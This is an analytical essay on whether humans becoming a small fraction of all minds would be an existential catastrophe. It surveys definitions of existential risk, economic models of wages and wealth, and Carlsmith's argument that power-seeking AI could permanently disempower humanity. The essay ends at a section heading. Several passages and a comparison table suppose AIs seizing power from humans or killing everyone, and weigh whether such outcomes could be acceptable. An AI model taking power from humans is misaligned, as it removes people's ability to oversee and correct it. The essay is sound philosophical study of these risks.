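# Humans as a Shrinking Fraction of the World: Existential Risk, Moral Harm or Neither

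## What it means for humans to be a shrinking fraction

Biological humans may one day make up only a small part of all the minds on Earth and hold only a small part of its wealth and power, mainly because artificial minds could multiply much faster than people do. Writers on AI and moral philosophy disagree about how bad that would be. Some fear an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had. Others see a different kind of moral harm, and still others see no harm in the shrinking share itself.

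Two writers set out much of this disagreement in an exchange in April and May 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. On 30 April, Vasco Grilo (2024) shared Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Cohen and Hutter argued that an AI system that learns to imitate people would probably not wipe them out, since no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they had. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He thought no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so there is no historical evidence of what a human would do with that ability.

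Grilo answered, in part, that people 500 years ago had little control over the people of today, and that this alone did not put them at high existential risk. Barnett accepted the point and predicted that humans would make up "an increasingly small fraction of the world" as AIs made up more of it. AIs may one day threaten biological humans the way industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. He thought this might not be very bad morally, or deserve to be called an "existential risk", because humans are not the only beings that matter morally. He still held that AI carries "a great risk to humanity".

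Grilo accepted the prediction but rejected the inference. He noted that people born before 1960 control an ever smaller fraction of the world's resources, yet he would not say that people born later pose a great risk to them. He proposed that AI would pose a great risk to humans if they could expect to suffer significantly more than in typical human lives while losing control over resources. He preferred "humans" to "humanity" because "humanity" sometimes includes other beings. Barnett replied that the young do pose some ordinary risks to the old, for example by voting to cut medical spending. He also suspected that he and Grilo had different time scales in mind, and said he was not much worried about the short and medium term.

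This exchange raises three questions. The first is whether the risk is to the humans alive at the time, the species, or a wider "humanity" that could include AIs. The second is whether the comparison with hunter-gatherers holds, since hunter-gatherers and people born before 1960 have both become a smaller fraction of the world but have fared very differently. The third is whether the outcome Barnett describes would be morally bad, and by what standard.

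### Digital minds, emulations and successors

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences and interests of its own. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) restrict the term to computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts they surveyed thought such systems are very likely possible in principle. Because experience is hard to detect from outside, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses five observable traits instead: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits to qualify, but not all. Shiller leaves open whether the systems that qualify have any experiences.

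An emulation, or upload, is a digital mind made by copying the workings of a particular human brain. It might remember a human childhood and think of itself as human, but it would not be a biological human. If a billion people left their bodies for computers, the biological human share of minds would fall, even if every one of them regarded the move as survival. "Successor" is a broader term for any kind of being that takes humans' place as the leading intelligent life from Earth, whether an AI, an emulation or a species genetically engineered from our own.

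The expectation that digital minds would outnumber people rests mostly on how easily software can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a digital mind can copy itself exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Each digital mind would probably also need less energy than a human. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio of 120 to 1, 990 billion digital minds would use about as much energy as 8.25 billion people. Shulman and Bostrom also think it likely that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than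 human brains, so a headcount might understate how much thinking and living they do in a year.

Nobody knows how soon any of this could happen. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that spans several orders of magnitude. If there were a few billion by 2050, humans would still be the majority. For humans to be one mind in a hundred, there would have to be far more digital minds than his central estimates.

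### Four totals

"The world" in Barnett's sentence could mean at least four totals: the number of minds, their wealth, their power to make decisions, or their welfare. Humans' share of one can change without their share of the others changing.

Headcount depends on what one counts as a single mind. One AI model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred minds, because he goes by what users meet and not by the hardware. Someone who counted running models would get one. In a world of 10 billion people and 990 billion virtual personalities, humans would be 1% of minds by the first method and about half by the second, if each model ran a hundred personalities. Shiller also tries out a weighting for degrees of mindedness. He scores each of his five traits from 1 to 3 and squares the sum, so a system with 10 points counts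 for about twice as much as a system with 7.

Humans can keep their wealth even as they become a smaller fraction of all minds. In an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, Robert Wiblin raised the possibility that humans own and operate all the AIs. The profits would then go to people, who could be 1% of minds and hold 100% of the property. Duvenaud welcomed protections of this kind, but pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and later lost most of its hold on government. Decision-making power should therefore be considered separately from wealth, because a group can keep its property for some time after it no longer commands armies, writes laws or runs firms.

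The human share of welfare depends on how many minds there are and how well each one lives. Take again 10 billion humans and 990 billion digital minds. If nothing can go well or badly for the digital minds, humans have all the welfare. If each digital mind is as well off as a human, the human share is 1%, and if each is ten times as well off, it is about 0.1%. The measure stops being useful once some lives are bad on balance. Suppose human welfare adds up to plus 10 units and digital welfare to minus 9. The total is then 1 unit, which makes the human share 1,000%.

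We can't tell from any of these four shares how many humans there are or how they live. The human share of minds falls whenever the number of digital minds grows faster than the number of humans, even if the human population is growing. Humans can also become richer while their share of wealth falls. Suppose they own all of an economy worth 100 units, and the economy then grows a thousandfold while their share drops to 1%. They now own 1,000 units, so if their number has not changed, they are on average ten times as rich.

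Even if humans keep a large share of the world's wealth, most of them could be destitute. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do practically all the work that people do, could push wages below what a worker needs to live on. If wages fell that far, people who own shares or land might prosper while people with only their labour to sell could not feed themselves, and the total wealth of humans could still rise.

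### Two cases

Two invented cases show that humans' share of all minds can be a poor measure of whether a catastrophe has occurred. In the first, 10 billion humans live in safety and comfort beside 990 billion digital minds. Ten billion is close to the likely peak of world population, 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the summary of the United Nations' population projections. Humans are 1% of all minds in this world, but no one has died or become poorer to bring that about, and there are more people than today.

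In the second case, civilisation collapses and 100 million people survive, almost 99% fewer than the 8.2 billion alive in 2024. There are no digital minds, so humans still make up 100% of the minds being counted. The collapse is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but whether it is an existential catastrophe in the strict sense depends on whether the survivors can recover.

A low human share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. This logical point does not settle whether a low share would make catastrophe more likely, because the first case assumes that the humans are secure. Someone who shares Barnett's long-run worry can accept that a secure 1% would be fine and still doubt that such a small group would stay secure for long among neighbours who outnumber it 99 to 1 and may think faster. That doubt is about cause and effect, so only evidence about economies,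 institutions and past encounters between peoples can help resolve it.

### The share humans have now

By some measures, humans are already a tiny fraction of the world. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of all living things by the carbon they contain. Humans account for about 0.06 of the roughly 550 gigatonnes, or about one part in nine thousand, while plants make up about 80%. Among animals, the human share is about 3%, although the animal total is uncertain by a factor of five.

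The fraction is far smaller by headcount. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are around 10 billion billion soil arthropods, mostly mites and springtails, or more than a billion for every person. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) estimates that surface soils hold 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, which are tiny roundworms, or about 54 billion per person. On these numbers, humans are roughly two in every hundred billion animals. Land livestock alone outnumber people by 24 billion to 8 billion, according to an amateur estimate in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*.

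Whether humans appear to be a small or large fraction depends on the total chosen. By mass, humans are 36% of all mammals, livestock and pets are 59%, and wild mammals are 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

Few people find the nematode figure alarming, because nematodes do not compete with humans for control of anything. Humans are a tiny share of the world's animals but hold most of the power to decide what happens on the planet's surface. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives one rough measure of human activity by multiplying the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. Wild land animals outweigh humans about tenfold, but humans, mostly in vehicles, account for some 40 times as much movement.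 Unlike nematodes, many digital minds might plan, trade, own things and give orders, and so compete with humans for control. Being a small share of the population has not harmed humans so far, but they have had no rivals of that kind.

Wild mammals have already become a much smaller fraction of all mammals by mass. Bar-On and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that wild mammals contained 0.04 gigatonnes of carbon before the large extinctions that humans helped to cause, and that they contain 0.007 today. Humans and their livestock have meanwhile grown to about 0.16. Even if wild mammals had kept their original mass, this growth would have cut their share from nearly 100% to 20%. Their actual share is about 4%, because they also lost more than four-fifths of their mass. A group's share can fall without its mass falling, but here the two declines had a common cause, as people hunted wild mammals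 and cleared land for livestock.

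## Definitions: risk to humanity and risk to humans

Barnett could consistently see "a great risk to humanity" in AI and hesitate to call it an "existential risk" if by "humanity" he meant biological humans and if existential risk concerns a wider group that could include AIs. The most widely used definitions of existential risk do concern a wider group, but they differ on who belongs to it.

### Intelligent life and moral agents

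Most later writers start from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), in 2002 he counted two kinds of disaster as existential: the destruction of all intelligent life that began on Earth, and a drastic and permanent cut in what such life could achieve. His 2013 definition, quoted in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), keeps both. On that definition, a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently destroy its "potential for desirable future development".

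Bostrom deliberately left Homo sapiens out of his definition. He saw no reason to think that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value" (quoted in Finneron-Burns, *'Humanity'*, The Monist). He wrote that if people evolved or re-engineered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people today, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

In his 2020 book The Precipice, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He included in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Humans are the only ones we know of, and Ord feared that if they failed, nobody would remain to push the world towards what is best or just.

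On either definition, AIs could replace humans without an existential catastrophe. Human-built AIs would come from Earth and might be intelligent, so they could fit Bostrom's description if "life" includes software. They would fit Ord's if they responded to moral reasons. Barnett's reluctance to speak of existential risk is therefore consistent with standard usage, as long as the AIs' future would be good.

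### Greaves's candidate definitions

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, examined several candidate definitions of existential catastrophe. The simplest is that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species.

Greaves rejects this for two reasons. First, humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe that anyone should try to avoid. Second, she thinks we should not fixate on the species. In her account, humans are special because of their intelligence and their unusually high degree of sentience, by which she means their capacity for well-being. If another kind of being with both properties took over as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, whether that being was a genetically enhanced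 posthuman, an AI or even a mutated competitor from the animal kingdom. But if AIs killed eight billion people to make room for themselves, the killing would be terrible even if everything afterwards went well.

Greaves's improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Earth-originating" includes descendants who have settled other planets. It also means that an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone here, because Greaves is concerned with the absolute amount of value lost, not the proportion. This distinction matters for Barnett's prediction because, if astronomers discovered a trillion aliens tomorrow, humans would become a tiny fraction of known minds without anyone being worse off.

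Extinction is still too narrow a test, because people who study existential risk also worry about disasters that leave survivors. Greaves gives three examples: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most people live badly, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In each case total welfare falls enormously because there are fewer people or their lives are worse.

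Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct instantly and painlessly. If events are judged after the fact, nobody can be sure at the time whether one qualifies, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may collapse. Trivial acts could also qualify. If helping someone across the road changes which people are later born, and one of them founds a permanent dictatorship a century from now, the good deed would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not absurd.

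The alternative is to use expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Let V be the expected value of the future on present evidence, V(C) its expected value if some event C happened, and V(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct now. C is then an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable. If V is 100 and V(X) is 0, an event that leaves an expected value of 8 is a catastrophe by either threshold. An event that leaves 40 is a catastrophe only by the lower one.

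Greaves calculates V(C) by asking how things would go if C happened, without treating C as evidence of what was already true, a method philosophers call counterfactual imaging. She does this because an event can be evidence of a disaster without causing it. In her example, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. If the public found out, they would lose hope for the future, but the discovery would do no further damage.

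The last approach is the one Bostrom and Ord took, the loss of potential. Greaves considers three readings of the word:

- Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse leaves the best future possible, and she thinks its arrival should still count as a catastrophe.
- It could mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best available course. This assumes away the very cases that cause concern, since people worry about permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act well.
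- It could simply mean expected value, in which case talk of potential adds nothing.

Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. The word "permanent" excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates a vast number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal.

This preferred definition has the odd consequence that a fall in the human share could be an existential catastrophe before anyone has come to harm. Suppose humans live unharmed as 1% of all minds, but their position now carries a 95% chance of a later disaster that would destroy everything of value. The expected value of the future has fallen by about 95%, so the catastrophe has already happened in Greaves's sense. For Sienicki and Sienicki, however, an existential outcome is something that actually occurs, and a low chance of survival is not itself extinction.

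Whether losing the human majority counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on how likely someone thought it was. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans remain the majority and 5 if they do not. Someone who thinks both equally likely puts its expected value at 52.5, so a future without a human majority would mean a loss of 47.5, or about 90%, which is a catastrophe. Someone who is 99% sure that humans will lose their majority starts from an expected value of 5.95, so the same event would mean a loss of only 0.95, or 16%. Greaves notes that an outcome whose probability is already close to 1 is close to being the status quo, and she accepts that verdicts depend on who is judging and when. But it would be strange if Barnett's future stopped being an existential catastrophe merely because he was confident that it was coming. The definition that judges after the fact avoids this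 problem because it does not depend on expectations.

The change could also be for the better. Greaves discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. She lists "friendly" advanced AI as one possible future example. If digital minds were numerous and lived well, a world in which humans were 1% of minds might qualify.

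### Human bodies, reason and flourishing

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, gives more weight to humans themselves. She starts with the dictionary definition of "humanity", all living human beings, and uses three imagined cases to argue that this definition is incomplete.

Finneron-Burns describes three cases and concludes that humans survive in each but humanity does not. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection removes people's ability to reason. They are still Homo sapiens, but they can no longer make art, do science or use complex language. In a variant, people lose their intelligence because they depend so heavily on technology. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because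 of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. If the definition left out bodies, humanity could continue without a single human body, provided people uploaded their minds to machines or built conscious AIs that made discoveries and enjoyed their lives. She includes bodies because she thinks many people would resist that conclusion. Under her definition, humanity would end if uploads or AIs replaced humans, even if the machines could do everything that humans can. She considers this no better than an ordinary human extinction, and she wants work on existential risk to concentrate on preserving human beings, their abilities and their flourishing.

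Finneron-Burns's three cases support only part of this definition. They show that the bare survival of the species is not enough, which Greaves could accept, since nearly all the value of the future is lost in each. But they don't show that human bodies are necessary. Only the case of uploads and AIs tests that, and there Finneron-Burns relies on the kinship people feel with their own kind, a moral consideration that needs its own defence. It is also odd to call Hell on Earth "extinction", because humanity would then return from extinction if the world government fell and people began to live well again.

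Although she disagrees with Greaves about replacement, her definition does not depend on the human share either. Ten billion people with a living culture would still count as humanity if they shared the world with 990 billion digital minds. The variant of The Stupid Virus is closer to what Barnett's critics might fear. If AIs did all the thinking, and people gradually lost the ability to reason or create anything of their own, humanity by her definition could end while the human population was still growing.

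### Extinction with and without successors

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, distinguishes several events that people call "human extinction". *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), an opinion article for Salon, defines three of them. Terminal extinction means that Homo sapiens disappears forever. Final extinction means that the species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

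Suppose a badly designed AI kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever. This is terminal extinction, because Homo sapiens has died out, but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who thinks that successors should be conscious or should care about more than paperclips. Usage is not settled. A comment under *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reserves "terminal extinction" for cases in which no successors remain.

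Torres argues that these differences can hide a deep disagreement. Two people may both say we must avoid human extinction, yet one wants to preserve Homo sapiens and the other would be content, or even pleased, to see a superior species replace it. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) therefore treats the statement "I oppose human extinction" as meaningless until the speaker explains which kind of extinction they mean and what they think is bad about it.

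*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) applies the point to Bostrom's definition. A superintelligent AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so if "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, an AI that killed every human being would not have caused human extinction. Torres compares this to genocide, which destroys one group rather than everyone. The argument is sound about the word "extinction", but Bostrom's definition also covers the loss of potential, so an AI that killed everyone and filled the world with paperclips would still have caused an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, replacing humans avoids existential catastrophe only if the replacements go on to do something worthwhile.

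Some researchers avoid the question by considering only whether the human species survives. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose this test because human survival is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. They leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained, because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most current safety research. Their choice is reasonable for a technical research programme but less useful for judging a future like Barnett's, in which emulations and AIs may make up most of the population.

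### Losing power without dying out

Humans could also survive in large numbers but lose control of their future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out an argument with six premises. The first is that powerful, goal-directed AI systems will become feasible by 2070, and the fifth is that some of them will permanently take power from nearly all humans. The sixth is that this disempowerment, if unintended, would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

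Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The sixth premise is not true by definition, because whether disempowerment would be such a catastrophe depends on what the AIs would do with their power. Carlsmith mentions several grounds for optimism. Intelligent systems might all come to pursue similar and worthwhile goals, or the AIs in charge might be conscious, enjoy their existence or share some human values. He doubts that AIs would adopt good goals simply because those goals are right, and finds the other possibilities harder to judge.

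Carlsmith also distinguishes between power that humans choose to share and power that AIs take from them. Sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right course, and he does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they build. He wants people to understand the options and choose among them while they still can.

Sienicki and Sienicki also treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome, separate from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It requires that humans lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, which could happen while people were numerous and prosperous. Handing tasks to machines is not enough, since people often delegate decisions and keep the power to change the arrangement.

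Carlsmith's distinction does not clearly classify Barnett's future. Suppose that humans gradually hand over firms, offices and armies to AIs because the AIs do the work better. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each such decision could be reasonable while all of them together weaken the institutions people could use to change course. Everyone would have chosen some part of the process without anyone choosing the result. The sixth premise applies to this future if "unintended" covers a result that nobody chose, but not if it covers only power that AIs seize against people's wishes.

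### Six futures

The table below applies these tests to six futures. For simplicity, each is permanent and arrives within the next century or so.

- No survivors or successors: an AI disaster kills everyone, and the machines then break down.
- Flourishing successors only: conscious AIs replace humans and live well.
- Non-sentient successors only: AIs that experience nothing replace humans, and never create any beings that do.
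- Humans a secure 1%: 10 billion people live in safety beside 990 billion flourishing digital minds and keep a real say in decisions.
- Humans a powerless 1%: the same people live in comfort, but AIs have taken all power from them without their consent.
- Everyone an upload: all humans freely choose to become emulations, which are conscious and live well, and no biological humans remain.

| Test | No survivors or successors | Flourishing successors only | Non-sentient successors only | Humans a secure 1% | Humans a powerless 1% | Everyone an upload |
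|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of Homo sapiens (Greaves's rejected candidate; terminal extinction in Torres) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Final extinction (Torres) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extinction or lost potential of Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Yes | No | Yes, if a desirable future needs experience | No | Unlikely | No |
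| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential (Ord) | Yes | No, if they are moral agents | Depends on whether they are moral agents | No | Unlikely, if the AIs are moral agents | No |
| Permanent loss of most expected value (Greaves's preference) | Yes | No | Yes, if value needs experience | No | Unlikely | No |
| End of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on whether they still flourish | Yes |
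| Permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans (Carlsmith) | Yes | Yes, if humans did not choose it | Yes, if humans did not choose it | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" means the future meets the test in that row. For Torres and Finneron-Burns, the test is whether a certain kind of extinction has occurred, which they do not equate with existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's premise describes only one kind of catastrophe, so a "No" in his row means the premise does not apply.

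None of these definitions counts the secure 1% as a catastrophe, not even those that give the most weight to human beings. The definitions differ on replacement, uploading and the loss of power. A falling human share matters to these differences only if it leads to one of those three outcomes.

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would probably not count the powerless 1% as a catastrophe, given how they treat replacement. If a world of flourishing successors is acceptable without any humans, adding 10 billion comfortable humans can hardly make it a disaster, unless powerlessness is so bad in itself that it outweighs everything else. Carlsmith's premise implies that it is a catastrophe, because he does not assume that the AIs in charge would flourish or do anything good. So the four differ mostly over what AIs that seize power would be like. All of them would call it an existential catastrophe if those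 AIs made the world worthless.

The verdicts on non-sentient successors differ because sentience and moral agency are different properties. Imagine machines that have no experiences but weigh moral arguments and act on them. Ord's "humanity" includes them because they are moral agents, but if they replaced humans, intelligent and sentient life would be extinct. Suppose instead that the successors were intelligent beings who enjoyed their lives but never responded to moral reasons. Their replacing humans would not count as extinction under Greaves's test, but on a literal reading of Ord, humanity would have ended, because nobody left could try to do what is right.

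Greaves regards Bostrom's and Ord's wordings as essentially equivalent. For most purposes they are, since humans are intelligent, sentient and capable of moral action, but AIs may have only some of these properties. In a different paper, which Torres quotes, Greaves and William MacAskill use a third criterion and extend "human" to any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Moral status is how much a being's interests count, and philosophers disagree about whether it depends on sentience, agency or something else.

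Greaves's preferred definition is more flexible than her extinction test. She notes that non-sentient AIs could replace humans without an existential catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. On this view, the long future needs to contain many good lives, but they need not be the lives of the beings in charge.

### What a definition can settle

People can settle whether a particular future is an existential catastrophe once they agree on a definition and on the facts of that future. If Barnett is using Bostrom's definition, he can correctly decline to call a world of flourishing AIs an existential catastrophe, and someone using Finneron-Burns's definition can correctly say that humanity has ended in that world. They may agree on everything that happens there and disagree only about a word. Grilo's preference for "humans" over "humanity" removes some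 of the confusion, because "a risk to humans" means the same thing whichever definition people use.

People who agree that Homo sapiens is extinct can still disagree about whether that is bad, and no definition can settle the disagreement. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and imagines an AI that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children. The last human dies about 120 years later. Torres holds that extinction is bad only if the process harms people, and so sees nothing bad here if the choice was free. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes, because of the happiness that would never exist.

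Greaves's preferred definition depends on a judgement of this kind. She uses premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an event must be to qualify, and acknowledges that qualifying events are terrible only if premature extinction is. To say whether Barnett's future would be bad, we need to know whether the successors would have good lives or good values, and whether it matters that they are not human.

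## Economic and evolutionary models of a falling human share

Humans could become a tiny fraction of the world without anyone attacking them or taking anything from them. Some other group's wealth would only have to grow faster than theirs for a few decades.

Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own the other 1%. Human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 30%. If humans start with a share s₀, and the growth rates are h for humans and g for AIs, the human share of wealth after t years is

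s(t) = s₀(1 + h)^t ÷ [s₀(1 + h)^t + (1 − s₀)(1 + g)^t].

With these numbers, the two groups are about equally rich after 20 years. After 40 years, humans own about 0.9% of the total but are 3.3 times as rich as they were at the start. A bigger head start would not help much. If humans began with 99.9%, the AIs would catch up after about 30 years instead of 20.

The human share of wealth could fall even if AIs were no better at investing. Suppose both groups earn 30% a year on what they own, but humans spend nine-tenths of their earnings on food, holidays and children, while the AIs reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 30%. The human share falls because people spend their money on things they enjoy, which is hardly a harm in itself.

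This calculation treats humans as a single owner of wealth. It leaves out what happens to people who live on wages, which humans own the wealth, and what their money will buy. Several economists have built models that deal with these questions.

### Hanson's emulation economy

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), started from a standard equation for an economy's output:

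Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson then defined labour as the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

Nobody builds intelligent machines while they are expensive. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to pay for themselves, investors build them in huge numbers. A human who does the same job can't charge more than the machine costs, so wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

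Hanson modeled economic growth with and without intelligent machines, using cautious numbers, including computer prices that halve every two years. In the model, world output grew by 4.3% a year without intelligent machines and by 45% a year with them. Ten years at the higher rate would multiply output about ninetyfold, while wages would fall to about a thirtieth of their old level. Wages might end up below what a human needs to stay alive, but income per person could still rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of the capital. Hanson also found that wages can rise with the economy again if people will always pay extra for a human waiter or nurse.

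His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, applies this reasoning to emulations, which he calls "ems". According to its website, the book assumes that people can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but can't usefully redesign them beyond a few tweaks. It also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, so ems have plenty of work to do.

Copying changes the labour market because an employer can train one worker and then copy that worker a million times. In a summary of the book on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and expects them to compete until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Humans can't compete at those wages and have to retire, but as a group they are rich and quickly get richer.

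In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that humans in an emulated-mind economy would get their money from property. If they own land or shares when the economy starts doubling every week, their investments will double every week too. He compared these humans to today's retirees, who produce little and live on what they own. He thought humans would keep their property for much the same reasons that retirees keep theirs, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

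In Hanson's world, humans are a tiny share of minds and earn almost none of the wages, but may hold a large share of the wealth and live very well. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that people can keep growing richer as their numbers rise, while Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps most people close to subsistence.

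Caplan also disputed Hanson's description of these humans as marginalised, like foragers and subsistence farmers in industrial society. On Econlib (2016), he asked readers to imagine foragers and farmers who owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. It would be strange to call such people marginal, even if none of them ran a company. The objection is a reason not to infer poverty from a small headcount, but it does not show that the owners would keep their 90%.

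The forecast is that humans become rich "collectively", but a person with no investments would not benefit from investments doubling in value. Hanson also thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something else happens, and says he does not know what. A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would experience that period as one or two thousand years, but it is too short for a human to rely on for retirement.

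### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a result more favorable to workers. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that total compute keeps growing without limit.

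He then divides work into two kinds. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, so the economy must either do more of it or pay ever higher prices for it. People value supplementary work, but growth can do without it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. He proves that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside humans, while some supplementary work may be left to people.

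Humans still earn wages in this economy because compute is scarce. If a job would take 10 units of compute, a person who does it frees 10 units for use elsewhere, and competition sets the wage at whatever those units can produce. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + C).

Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Total wages are A × C, so labour's share of income is C ÷ (Q + C). If C and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900, the economy grows fiftyfold and workers' share falls to 1%. Their total wages stay the same, and all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

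The human share could fall far below 1%. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all computers together can now perform about 10^21, and that the total could one day reach 10^54. At the top estimate for the brain, 8.2 billion people together perform about 10^28 operations a second. That is far more than today's computers can perform, but it would be about one part in 10^26 of a total of 10^54.

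Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before the change. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce what they earned before the change, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn after it. If their old wages were higher, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

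This result applies to the total, and individual workers could lose badly. Wages can drop suddenly if programs for automating work arrive when compute is already plentiful. In such a transition, a worker's pay always drops when the last task that used their skill is automated.

Hanson's workers fare worse than Restrepo's because he assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. In Restrepo's model, doubling both workers and compute doubles output, so another unit of compute is as useful when there are a trillion units as when there are a million. In Hanson's, each new machine adds less than the one before, and investors keep adding machines as long as falling prices make them worth buying. We'd expect such diminishing returns if something outside the equation, such as land, stayed fixed.

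Some people expect trade to protect wages whichever model is right, since productive countries gain from trading with unproductive ones. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, replies that this principle implies only that both sides can gain from trade, not that the terms will let both make a living.

### Who would own the capital

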